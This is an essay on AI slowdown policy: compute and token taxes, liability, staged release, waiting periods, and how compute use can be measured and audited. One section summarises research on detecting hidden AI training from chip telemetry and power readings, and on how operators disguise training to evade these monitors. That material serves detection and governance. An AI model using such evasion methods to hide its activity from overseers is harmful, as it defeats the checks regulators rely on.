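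Firms move too quickly because they ignore some of the damage to others. The correct tax equals the expected value of the damage they ignore. Suppose that in one industry this damage would equal twice the industry's output. With Acemoglu and Lensman's other figures, the first year's tax is about 71% of output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, but 500% if it grows by 3.8%. The tax rises so sharply because they discount future gains and losses by 4% a year, so when growth is almost as fast, damage in the distant future counts nearly as much as damage today. The formula gives no answer if growth reaches 4%.

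A single tax rate also can't change which industries adopt first, so Acemoglu and Lensman would combine it with a temporary ban on the most harmful uses. Their case for waiting assumes that society learns about the danger over time regardless of how many people use the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, a long delay is less useful.

### Testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues study the case where use does reveal the danger. In their model, a developer can release a product to everyone or first try it on a limited group and then decide whether to release it more widely. The harm grows with the number of users, and almost all of it falls on other people. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

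A tax equal to the damage that actually occurs would work if everyone agreed about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects a small tax bill, so it releases too much. Suppose a product is worth 10 per user, the regulator expects 15 of harm per user, and the developer expects 6. The developer then expects to gain 4 per user after paying the tax.

The regulator could avoid this problem by charging its own estimate of 15 in advance. In the model, that charge, with a small correction, is enough to settle whether a product should go on sale after a test, but not how large the test should be. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable launch, so it values the test more than the regulator does.

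For example, suppose the chance of learning something useful rises with the square root of the share of people in the test. The best test size then depends on the ratio between the expected later gain from the information and the immediate harm from exposing one more person. A regulator that puts this ratio at 0.4 would test on 4% of the population, while a developer that puts it at 0.8 would test on 16%.

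A regulator that knew the developer's beliefs could adjust the tax to bring the test down to 4%. But if it has to ask, developers have a reason to overstate their pessimism, because that lowers their tax. A single tax rate gets the size of the test right only on average, so the most optimistic developers would still test on too many people.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose limits in two stages. First, the regulator allows full release of the product if the expected harm is low, and otherwise caps the number of test users. Every developer in the model tests on as many users as the cap allows, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. After the test, the regulator either approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it.

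This produces the best possible outcome in their model, but the result is weaker evidence against taxes than it sounds. They compare it with a tax at a constant rate per user. They also show that a tax that jumps sharply when a developer strays from the ideal size would work equally well, though such a tax is effectively a limit with a financial penalty.

Their rule also has weaknesses when applied to frontier AI. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the harm to choose the size of the test. In the model, a test on 4% of the population does about 4% of the harm, but a single tester could use an AI model to help make a biological weapon. A company could choose its testers carefully, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks. A test on users also comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is training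 a model or using it internally.

The two stages also work only if the developer can withdraw the product. If a release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is to allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about taxes. In this model, two rival technologies may each be harmful, and scientists choose which one to improve. An advance tax on the seller, equal to the expected harm, leads to the best use of both technologies and the best division of research between them. The government doesn't need to adjust the tax when the true harm becomes clear.

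Gans disagrees with Guerreiro and colleagues because their models make different assumptions about beliefs. In Gans's model, the regulator and the firm see the same evidence and draw the same conclusions. This is a reasonable assumption for well-studied harms such as air pollution. Hidden differences in belief seem harder to ignore for frontier AI, because leading researchers disagree about whether the main dangers are real.

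### A hard limit for the worst case

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the regulator knows even less. In their model, a developer learns about the dangers of its technology while building it, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case.

Governments should charge developers a fixed fee to take part and set a hard limit on research, without taxing each extra unit below the limit. A developer that discovers serious danger before reaching the limit will stop on its own. By then a more cautious regulator would also want it to stop, so a tax on each unit isn't needed and might make the developer abandon a project worth continuing.

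The limit protects against "weak optimism", in which each stage of development passes without an accident and leaves the developer just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. If the regulator is much more worried about large losses than the developer is, a tax at a constant rate can allow an unlimited loss. The tax makes the developer need slightly more good news to continue at each stage, but in the worst case it gets just enough each time.

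Calero would instead charge a rising tax on each unit below the ceiling. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't rule this out, since they show that a tax that rises steeply enough also prevents unlimited losses. They prefer no tax below the limit because they plan for the worst case. A regulator with a fair idea of what developers are learning might do better with a rising tax, especially if it also wants to reduce gradual harms.

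The fee in their model is very large because it equals everything the developer expects to gain by going up to the limit before it has learned anything. If the expected gain is $30 billion, the fee is also $30 billion. Their argument doesn't depend on revenue, though, and the fee matters less if the government cares mostly about safety.

When the regulator also learns, Koh and Sanguanmoo would adjust the limit, but only in response to what the regulator itself has learned. Calero's idea of raising a company's cap when it submits an approved safety case fits this result only if the regulator can check the evidence rather than having to take the company's word.

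### Liability as a price paid afterwards

Liability law also puts a price on harm, which the firm pays after the damage has happened. The government doesn't have to estimate the harm in advance, because a court can charge for what occurred. The firm estimates the harm itself when it decides what to do.

Gans finds that liability can have an advantage over a tax when the government can tax only proven harms. Suppose technology A is worth 20 to a firm and does 12 of damage, while technology B is worth 10 and has a 40% chance of doing 12 of damage. Society would gain 8 from A and an average of 5.2 from B. If the government taxes A by 12 and leaves B untaxed, the firm gets 8 from A and 10 from B, so it chooses B. Under liability, the firm also has to account for the damage B might cause, so it chooses A.

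Under Gans's assumptions, liability does at least as well as a tax on proven harms, and the tax does at least as well as banning the use of a harmful technology. Banning research on the technology does worst. This ranking assumes that further improvement can make a harmful technology worth having. Gans accepts that the case for bans is stronger if the harm is too large for any improvement to offset.

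Liability deters a firm less when the damage is more than it can pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. The most the developer can lose is $50 billion, so it expects to pay $0.5 billion, one twentieth of the expected damage. A start-up with $1 billion would expect to pay $10 million for the same risk. The larger developer could, however, pay in full for damage of $20 billion.

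Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar result by assuming that a developer can never pay more than its sales revenue. Charging the developer for damage afterwards then fails, even when everyone agrees about the risks. Because the developer pays an advance tax before any disaster, the tax still leads it to decide correctly whether to release a product after a test, but not to choose the right test size.

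Courts would also have to establish which model caused the damage, and some harms may appear only years later. After a loss-of-control catastrophe, there might be no court able to award damages. Compulsory insurance could make developers pay some of the cost in advance, since insurers would charge riskier developers more. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies, and an insurer can go bankrupt too.

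Liability works best for moderate harms that are easy to trace and that the developer can afford to compensate. It is weakest for the catastrophic risks that most worry advocates of slower AI development.

### Waiting periods and other non-price proposals

Some of the main proposals of 2026 would slow frontier AI without putting a price on it. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

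Under the delay formula from the previous section, a tax would have to be 16% to 25% to delay compute purchases by 60 to 90 days if the elasticity is 1, and 65% to 112% if it is 0.3. These rates are well above those in the current bills. A constant tax also causes this delay only once, while a waiting period applies again to each new model that is much stronger. A waiting period would delay a company by less than its full length if the company could do other useful research in the meantime.

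A waiting period does not require officials to put a value on the harm or guess how developers will respond to a price, but they still have to decide what counts as a much stronger model. Waiting also burdens a company somewhat as a price would, because the company loses some of its lead over competitors who aren't waiting. That loss is greatest when the race is closest, which is when a tax of a few per cent would have the least effect.

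In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, waiting 75 days without a disaster would lower the estimated risk only from 20% to about 19.8%. A wait of that length does little good if the government only watches for trouble, but it could be much more useful if outside evaluators test the model during that time, as in the staged release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

Calero generally prefers a gradual slowdown to a pause, but thinks a pause could be right if harm rises very suddenly, if there are no good warning signs before dangerous capabilities appear, or if society needs more time to prepare than a slowdown would provide.

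The government also has to decide when to tighten these restrictions. Calero suggests tightening them automatically once the evidence passes a set threshold, because officials may react too slowly. A government could set up a weak version of the system early and strengthen it if the evidence became more worrying, which might be easier politically than imposing strict rules all at once. Calero also sees a case for waiting until the system is clearly necessary, because a government with the power to slow AI may use it even when another policy would work better.

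## Must a government know each user's use, or only the total?

A cap on each company's compute works only if officials know how much each company uses. A flat tax requires far less information, because a seller can add it to every bill and report one total to the government each quarter. Better information lets a government aim a tax at the people who do the harm. But gathering it costs money, and records of what people type into a model are private, so the gain has to be large enough to justify the expense and the loss of privacy.

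### What officials need for each tax

To collect a uniform tax, officials need each seller's total and nothing about its customers. AI companies already have these totals because they bill by the token. A seller could still change what it counts as a token. Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that, to prevent this, his bill taxes the larger of token value and revenue.

Some refinements to a tax require little extra information. If a token tax exempts businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood want, the seller also has to know whether each buyer is a business. Sellers in countries with a value-added tax already check this through registration numbers. Calero's higher rate for more capable models requires sales figures for each model, which the seller needs anyway because models have different prices.

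A progressive tax requires more information than a flat tax because the rate on the next unit depends on how much the payer has already used. Officials must know each payer's total use and who controls each payer. A tax matched to harm requires the most information, since officials must know what each user does with the model. The House token tax bill's rule for open-weight models already requires some of this information.

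| Tax | What officials need to collect it | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform tax on sellers | Each seller's total | Redefining the unit; cheap sales to affiliates |
| Tax on final consumers only | Also whether each buyer is a business | Households buying through a business |
| Higher rate for more capable models | Each seller's sales by model | Making a model look weaker than it is |
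| Progressive tax | Each payer's total and who controls the payer | Splitting up; resale |
| Tax matched to harm | What each user does | False declarations; resale |

Choosing the tax rate takes different information from collecting the tax. A finance ministry that only wants revenue doesn't need to know about harm. To set a corrective tax, officials need to estimate how much harm each kind of user does and how strongly each responds to price. They can make those estimates from surveys and samples, without records on every customer.

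### The best single rate

*Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) shows that when users do different amounts of harm but all have to pay the same rate, the best rate is an average of their harms, weighted by how much each user cuts back when the price rises.

Suppose two groups each buy 50 units of compute. Group A does no harm and buys 3 fewer units for every $1 of tax. Group B does $10 of harm per unit and buys 1 fewer unit for every $1 of tax. Ideally, A would pay nothing and B would pay $10 a unit. If everyone must pay the same rate, $5 looks like the natural choice, because that is the average harm per unit. Diamond's formula gives half of that:

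best rate = (3 × $0 + 1 × $10) / (3 + 1) = $2.50

Only the units that buyers give up matter. When the tax is $2.50, the last unit a buyer gives up was worth $2.50 more to them than it cost to supply. Society gains only if that unit did more than $2.50 of harm. Three of every four units given up come from A and do no harm, and the fourth does $10 of harm, so the average harm is $2.50. Raising the tax further would cost buyers more than it saved everyone else.

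| Tax per unit | A buys fewer by | B buys fewer by | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 for everyone | 7.5 | 2.5 | $12.50 |
| $5 for everyone | 15 | 5 | $0 |
| $10 for everyone | 30 | 10 | −$100 |
| $0 for A, $10 for B | 0 | 10 | $50 |

The best uniform rate achieves a quarter of the benefit of individual rates. A rate equal to the average harm has no net benefit, because A's losses cancel out the benefit of B's cutbacks. Charging everyone the right rate for B is much worse than having no tax.

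If the responses were reversed, with B cutting 3 units per dollar and A cutting 1, the best rate would be $7.50 and would achieve three quarters of the ideal gain. When one group is harmless, a uniform tax can achieve a share of the ideal gain equal to the harmful group's share of the cutbacks. So a uniform tax works better when harmful users are more sensitive to price.

Diamond's rule can fail when one person's use affects how much others want to use, as on crowded roads, the case Diamond had in mind. Struyven's MIT teaching notes, *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (2012), give an example with two drivers who get in each other's way. One cares about the toll and the other about traffic. A toll equal to 10% of the cost of driving cuts the first driver's travel by 17%, but the second drives 16% more because the road is emptier. The best toll in this example is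 zero, even though both drivers harm each other.

A uniform tax could also move compute towards the users it was supposed to restrain if chips are scarce. When cloud companies have more customers than capacity and make some of them wait, a tax might drive away university groups and start-ups, which would shorten the queue for a frontier developer that hardly notices the price.

### How much a rough rate loses

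Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, extend this reasoning to any number of users or products. Society's loss from an imperfect tax is half the sum, over all users, of each user's price response multiplied by the square of the error in that user's tax. In the example, the $2.50 tax is $2.50 too high for A and $7.50 too low for B:

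remaining loss = ½ × (3 × 2.5² + 1 × 7.5²) = $37.50

That is what remains of the $50 loss that would occur without a tax. Because the formula squares the errors, a tax that is wrong by $10 for one user causes as much loss as a tax that is wrong by $5 for each of four similar users. A few users whose tax is far off can therefore account for most of the loss.

The formula also gives the value of better information. Suppose four groups of customers each cut their use by one unit per dollar of tax. Two groups use a weaker model and cause $0 and $4 of harm per unit, respectively. The other two use a stronger model and cause $4 and $12.

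| Tax | What officials must know about harm | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $88 |
| $5 for everyone | The overall average | $38 |
| $2 on the weaker model, $8 on the stronger | The average for each model | $20 |
| A separate rate for each group | Each group's harm and who belongs to it | $0 |

The uniform tax removes more than half of the loss, and separate rates for the two models remove 47% of the rest. The choice of model also explains 47% of the variation in harm, a share that statisticians call R². Jacobsen and colleagues show that the two shares always match under their assumptions, so an official who can estimate R² can tell, without knowing how buyers respond to price, how much of the remaining loss a cruder tax would leave.

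They tested the method on real policies. American fuel-economy rules work like a tax on each car model's fuel use per mile, but they ignore how many miles the model is driven over its lifetime. Fuel economy explains only 29% of the variation in lifetime carbon emissions between models, and the rules capture about a quarter to a third of the gain possible under a policy that also counted lifetime mileage. Errors in the laboratory fuel tests mattered far less, since rules based on an older, less accurate test still captured more than 95% of the possible gain.

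The same is probably true of AI taxes. Miscounting tokens by a few per cent would do little damage, but a tax that ignores what the tokens are for could miss most of the benefit. However, the method assumes that each unit from a given source does the same harm however much people use. That is reasonable for carbon dioxide but not for a model that becomes dangerous once it passes a threshold.

### Splitting up and reselling

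A uniform tax raises the same amount however a given total of use is divided among companies. At a 10% rate, one company that uses 190 units owes the cost of 19 units, and two companies that use 95 each together owe the same. Only a tax proportional to use works this way. Companies can lower their tax by splitting up if the rate rises with use, or by merging if it falls.

A company can cut its tax substantially by splitting off only part of its use. In the earlier illustration of Calero's progressive tax, a company that uses 190 units owes the cost of 25 units. If it moves 50 units to a separate company, it owes the cost of only 4.

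American tax law has a standard defence against companies that split up to stay below a threshold. Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, applies its $200 million threshold jointly to companies that the tax code already treats as a single employer, which are broadly those with more than half of their ownership in common. The bill also counts connected sites under common control as one data centre, so an owner can't stay below its 20-megawatt threshold by dividing up the land.

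Ownership rules don't cover arrangements made by contract. A developer could pay an independent firm to run experiments for it. Calero's broad definition of R&D compute might cover this if officials can see the contract. A cloud company with a 30% stake in a developer would also remain a separate payer under the ownership test, however closely the two work together.

Resale causes a similar problem. Suppose the next unit of compute costs a large developer $150 including tax, while a small firm below the threshold pays $100. If the small firm rents the unit and resells it to the developer for $120, both gain and the government collects nothing. Officials can prevent this by taxing whoever uses the compute, but then they need more than the seller's records.

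Companies commonly resell model access. A software company might buy tokens from a developer and sell an AI assistant to a thousand small firms. A progressive token tax would treat the software company as one very large user and charge its top rate on the small firms' use. A bank that spread heavy use across twenty such products wouldn't show up as a large user.

This kind of planning can also reduce what a uniform tax collects. A developer could sell $1 billion worth of access to its own subsidiary for $100 million, and the subsidiary could build it into a product that has no separate charge for AI. A 3% tax on the internal price would collect $3 million instead of $30 million. The House token tax bill's alternative charge, 2% of the tokens' market value, would still collect $20 million.

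### Charging each developer for the group's total

Officials can sometimes measure what a group does in total but not what each member does. For example, when rain washes fertiliser from many farms into the same river, a water sample shows how much is there but not which farms it came from. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed that each farm pay a set rate for every unit of pollution in the whole river above a target, and receive the same rate for every unit below it. Karp, an economist at Berkeley, calls this an ambient tax.

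The idea draws on the theory of teams. Suppose five partners share their firm's revenue equally, and one of them could work an extra hour that earns the firm $100. The partner would receive only $20, so they won't work the hour if they value their time at $50. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that an outsider can solve this free-rider problem with a scheme that doesn't balance the budget. The outsider could pay every partner $100 for each extra $100 the firm earns, in exchange for a large fixed fee agreed beforehand. Each partner would then gain the full $100 from working the extra hour.

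Segerson's tax uses the same principle. Suppose officials can measure the combined research compute of five frontier developers, the target is 500 units, and each unit causes $10 of harm. Each developer pays $10 for every unit by which the group exceeds the target. Once the group is over the target, a developer that uses one more unit adds $10 to its own bill, which equals the harm, so it has the right incentive even though nobody has measured its individual use.

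But the other four developers' bills also rise by $10. If the group uses 520 units, each developer pays $200 and the government collects $1,000 for $200 of extra harm. If the group uses 480 units, the government pays out $1,000 for a reduction worth $200. If the five developers split the true cost instead, the payments would match the harm, but each developer would pay only $2 for an extra unit and would use too much.

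A group this small could easily coordinate. If the five developers act as one, an extra unit costs them $50 in total, so they would give up a unit worth $30 more than it costs to supply, even though it does only $10 of harm. They could also agree to cut back below the target and share the government's payments. A regulator that expected this could lower the rate to $2, but if the developers then stopped cooperating, each would again pay only a fifth of the harm it caused. Competition authorities normally try to prevent rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, but this tax would reward such agreements.

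A tax on group totals can also discourage start-ups and encourage mergers. A start-up that uses a single unit would owe the same $200 as the largest developer when the group uses 520, so it might never enter the market. If officials exempted newcomers, one that used 50 units would still add $500 to each established developer's bill. Two developers could halve their combined bill by merging. A progressive tax instead encourages companies to split.

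Segerson also considered replacing the per-unit rate with a fixed penalty on every company whenever the group exceeds its target. The penalty must be large if each company has only a small effect on the outcome. Suppose an extra experiment is worth $200 million to a developer and raises the chance of missing the target by two percentage points. The penalty would have to be at least $10 billion to deter the developer. A start-up with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the extra risk costs it $20 million on average and it still runs the experiment. If a group of five companies misses the target, the government would demand $50 billion in total, including from companies that may have done nothing wrong.

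Segerson assumed that polluters don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when team members mind risk. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres has good reason to care about risk, especially if its tax bill depends on what its rivals do.

Taxing a handful of frontier developers as a group would bring these problems with little benefit. Their compute sits in large data centres and appears in contracts and invoices, so officials can find each company's total far more easily than they could trace fertiliser back to a field. Group taxes make more sense where individual contributions are hidden. For example, officials could test the best models every few months to see how fast the whole field was moving, but they could not tell how much each company's research had contributed, because the companies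 learn from each other. A charge on the pace of the field would still give the companies reasons to collude and merge.

Governments could also keep a group tax in reserve. Segerson and Wu (2006) study a regulator that lets polluters meet a target voluntarily and imposes a tax on the group's total if they fail. Whether meeting the target at the lowest cost is the only stable outcome depends on the tax's design and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively. A threat to cut subsidies works the same way. For this to work on AI developers, the subsidy must be worth more than the compute they would give up, and the first-year deduction is worth only about 3% of the price of a chip.

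### Chips and research compute

For a tax on chips, sellers' totals are easy to get but don't show who uses the chips, which matters most. Suppose the five best-resourced developers buy 40% of the world's AI compute and have an elasticity of 0.3, while everyone else has an elasticity of 1. Suppose also that only the five cause external harm, equal to 60% of the price of each unit they buy. When the price rises by 1%, the five buy 0.12 fewer units out of every 100 sold, and everyone else buys 0.6 fewer. The five therefore account for a sixth of the cutbacks.

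Under Diamond's rule, the best uniform chip tax is 10%, which captures only a sixth of the gain from a 60% tax on the five alone. A uniform tax equal to the average harm, 24%, would leave society worse off than no tax. These figures are invented, and a uniform tax would capture 40% of the gain if everyone had the same elasticity. But the leading developers are probably less sensitive to price than most buyers, so a uniform chip tax is poorly suited to them.

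To tax only the five, officials must know how much compute each company uses, including what it rents. This information is commercially sensitive, but it concerns companies rather than people, and tax authorities already keep company accounts confidential. It is harder to stop exempt buyers from renting their chips to the five.

For research compute, the total may be enough if the concern is that AI as a whole is advancing too fast. An operation adds about as much to the pace whichever developer runs it, so a single rate for all developers works nearly as well as separate rates. Officials need separate figures for each company if the concern is that one of them will cross a dangerous threshold. There are so few payers that collecting five totals is hardly more difficult than collecting one.

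Officials can't easily learn the purpose of each experiment, because research that makes models safer uses the same chips in much the same way as research that makes them more capable. A lower tax rate for safety research would be appealing, but developers would have a reason to label as much work as possible as safety research, and officials would need to understand the work itself to challenge those labels.

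For strain on the power grid, the useful figure is each site's total electricity use, which the local utility already has. A single national rate would ignore how close each grid is to its limit. Jacobsen and colleagues found that a uniform policy for refrigerators lost little by ignoring regional differences in power plants' carbon emissions, but grid capacity shortages probably vary more from place to place.

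### Customers and their privacy

Customers of an API differ far more than developers do. A 10% tax won't deter a criminal who expects to steal $10,000 with the help of a 16-cent request. Because the tax barely affects this user's behavior, the user has almost no weight in Diamond's formula. Even very large harm therefore barely raises the best uniform rate, and a higher rate would mostly burden everyone else.

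A spammer, by contrast, might pay 0.1 cents in tokens for each message and earn 0.12 cents on average, so a 25% tax would make the business unprofitable. A tax based on total sales can therefore reduce harms that depend on a large volume of cheap output, without officials needing to know who the spammers are.

To charge the criminal the right rate, the provider would have to read the request, work out its purpose and report that purpose to the tax office. The tax would then be pointless, because a provider that knew a request would help with a theft should refuse it. For serious misuse, information about individual customers helps a provider decide whom to serve but does little to improve a tax.

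Recording what each customer uses AI for could also do a lot of damage. People ask models about illnesses, debts and divorces, and companies paste in contracts and unpublished designs. Spending records reveal little of this, but records of what each customer did would reveal nearly all of it. Once a government has such records, other agencies will want to use them, and thieves will try to steal them. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to collect token data for the tax "while preserving privacy", which is realistic for totals but much harder if the rate depends on what each request was for.

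American law is also making such records harder to demand. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carried out a search under the Constitution when they made Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The case concerned police, not tax collectors, but it suggests that a government isn't automatically entitled to personal data held by a company. The SECURE Data Act, a House Republican privacy bill from April, would require companies to minimise the data they keep (*April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), while a tax based on each user's purposes would push them to keep more.

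Jacobsen and colleagues note that the extra amount a government spends on a more precise policy should not exceed the loss from the cruder one. In the example with four groups of customers, separate rates for the two models leave a loss of $20. If identifying each customer's group costs society more than that, including the loss of privacy, the government should collect only the total use of each model.

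Even complete records of use might not show whether AI has replaced a worker. An employee who drafts letters with a model and a company that has replaced the employee with the same model may send very similar requests. To tell them apart, officials need to know what happened to the job, which appears in the employer's payroll records but not in its token bill. Ramzanali's options for taxing employers include a tax on layoffs. Officials could collect it without knowing anything about AI use, but it would also apply to companies that cut staff for other reasons and would miss those that stopped hiring.

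## How can compute and token use be measured for tax?

Tax authorities mostly rely on records that businesses already keep, and they check one company's books against another's. The AI industry produces such records at five main points, from the sale of a chip to the bill for a request. Only the developer's accounts show both how much compute it used and for what purpose, and outsiders can't easily check them.

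### Where officials can take a reading

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip designers, importers and buyers | Number, type and price of chips | Whether the chips are running, for whom and on what |
| Data-centre power | Utilities and site operators | Electricity used at each site | Which work used it; power from on-site generators |
| Cloud bills | Cloud companies and their customers | Chip type, hours, price and customer | What the customer ran; companies that use their own chips |
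| Internal accounts | Developers | Each job, including experiments and failed runs | Whatever the developer leaves out or mislabels |
| API bills | Providers, resellers and customers | Model, tokens and price | Training, internal use and models that customers run themselves |

Officials can use chip sales to work out the most compute a company could use, but not how much it did use. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could do at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the actual total is lower. It would be 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> if the chips averaged 40% of full speed, and 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> if they averaged 38%. The amount owed under a per-operation tax, and whether the company crosses a legal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, therefore depend on a percentage that only the company's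 own logs record.

AI chips are also resold and moved between countries. An international registry, one of the options Sastry and colleagues discuss, would let officials track them after the first sale. Power meters offer a rough check on reported use, since a company that reports idle chips shouldn't be drawing full power.

Cloud bills are more useful for a tax because they name the customer. But a bill for reserved capacity, which accounts for much of what Anthropic owes, doesn't show whether the chips were used. A developer can also spread its training across several cloud companies so that each sees only a part. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this "compute structuring". Officials can defeat it by adding up a customer's bills from every supplier, if they all carry the same customer name.

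Those bills also help check a developer's internal accounts. If a developer rented 130 million chip-hours and its accounts cover only 100 million, it has to explain the other 30 million. The comparison can't show whether the developer labelled the 100 million honestly.

### What European law already makes firms count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, these duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could start fining companies a year later. Any company near the threshold therefore needs a way to count its training compute.

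The count of training operations is less useful for a tax than for a threshold. A company far above a threshold can miscount by 20% and still know which side it is on, but under a tax per operation the same error would change its bill by 20%. The count also covers only the training of one model, which uses a small share of a developer's R&D compute.

Even a single model's compute count is open to dispute. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording covers the newer sources of capability in reasoning models unless regulators interpret it quite broadly. The revoked American order had a second threshold that relied less on a company's logs, because an inspector could check it by counting chips. It covered data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example.

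### Telling training from inference

A tax on research compute that exempts customer service requires someone to tell the two apart. A cloud company can do part of this without seeing its customers' models or data. Inference uses only a forward pass, in which the model processes text and produces a result. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari explain that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens.

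Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari took nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, and used them to build a classifier that recognises AI training. It was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training and mistaking about 3% of other work for training.

Errors of this size matter less for a tax than for a ban, because a tax depends only on each company's total training time. If a developer spent 60% of its chip time on training, the classifier would estimate 60.6%, and officials who knew the error rates could correct the estimate. The same error is more serious for a company that does no training, because the classifier would count 3% of its chip time as training.

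The results were worse when the operator tried to hide its training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each on a classifier that had not been trained on that family. Average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to between 43% and 87% when the operator knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

Whether the readings can be trusted also depends on who controls the machine. A customer that rents chips can't normally alter what the cloud company reads from them, but a developer that runs its own data centre can send false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method works in that case only if the chip protects the readings from tampering.

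An inspector could instead clamp a sensor around the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that their classifier had not been trained on. When they tried four ways of disguising training, an improved classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes small weight updates into a stream of inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

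Disguising training as inference slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. A developer that loses 28% of its speed pays about 39% more for the same training, so it wouldn't hide training to avoid a 10% tax. The extra cost matters more for a tax than for a ban because the developer can pay the tax instead. That cost could be much lower if the inference used as cover were useful. Gargiulo and Kulp used decoy requests, but a developer with millions of customers could use real ones. However, the disguise that was hardest to detect adjusts only a small part of an existing model, so a developer couldn't use it to build a new frontier model.

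Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a system that learns what an operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to follow up one by one.

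Putting a sensor on every chip would also require a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores whether one meter outside a data centre could distinguish the power pattern of a large training run from the site's other power use. Its power traces come from a mathematical model, so the method still needs testing at a real data centre.

None of these methods can separate research from customer service, because much research, such as generating synthetic data, is inference. Even a perfect classifier of training and inference would group the two together, and a developer's staff could run most of their experiments on model behavior without updating any weights. To tax all R&D compute, officials would still need the developer's records of who requested each job.

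### Why a token is a poor unit

Tokens seem easier to tax because, as the National Law Review points out, AI providers already track and bill for them. But a token, unlike a litre of fuel, isn't a fixed amount. Each developer chooses a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and one might treat "Morocco" as a single token while another cuts it into three. The count for the same sentence also varies between languages, so Irwin and colleagues would adjust their rates for language.

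Tokens also differ in price. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens cost 16 cents, while 2,000 input and 10,000 output tokens cost about 42 cents. A fixed tax per token would be the same for both. Providers may also charge separate rates for text the system has recently processed and stored. As the National Law Review notes, less efficient models use far more tokens for the same task, so the tax would depend on which model a business chose.

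Customers can't see many of the tokens they pay for. Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and most large providers hide this text but charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o4-mini in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were hidden reasoning, so the customer could check only 326.

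### The three-stage audit

Irwin and colleagues would make cloud companies responsible for checking these counts before reporting the tax to the government. If one kind of check fails, the company moves on to a more intrusive one.

As a first check, the cloud company compares the developer's reported usage with its own logs, which requires no access to the model's internals. Irwin and colleagues, drawing on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), say that the largest cloud companies already record how much compute customers use and for what type of work. The law would have to require them to record tokens as well.

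If the outside check can't settle the token count, the cloud company applies a standard rate based on the average number of tokens each type of model uses per request. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway, which taxes oil at an official "norm" price so that companies can't lower their tax by reporting a low one. Norway only has to estimate the price because it can count the barrels, but the AI version would have to estimate the quantity, which varies enormously. If the standard is 2,000 tokens per request, a service that answers short questions with 500 tokens pays four times what it owes. A service whose agents use 50,000 tokens per request pays a twenty-fifth of what it owes, so it has an incentive to make its counts impossible to verify.

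Irwin and colleagues would have an independent commission update the standards and set separate ones for each language. The cloud company would also need to know which model had answered, but a developer could claim to have used a model with a lower standard.

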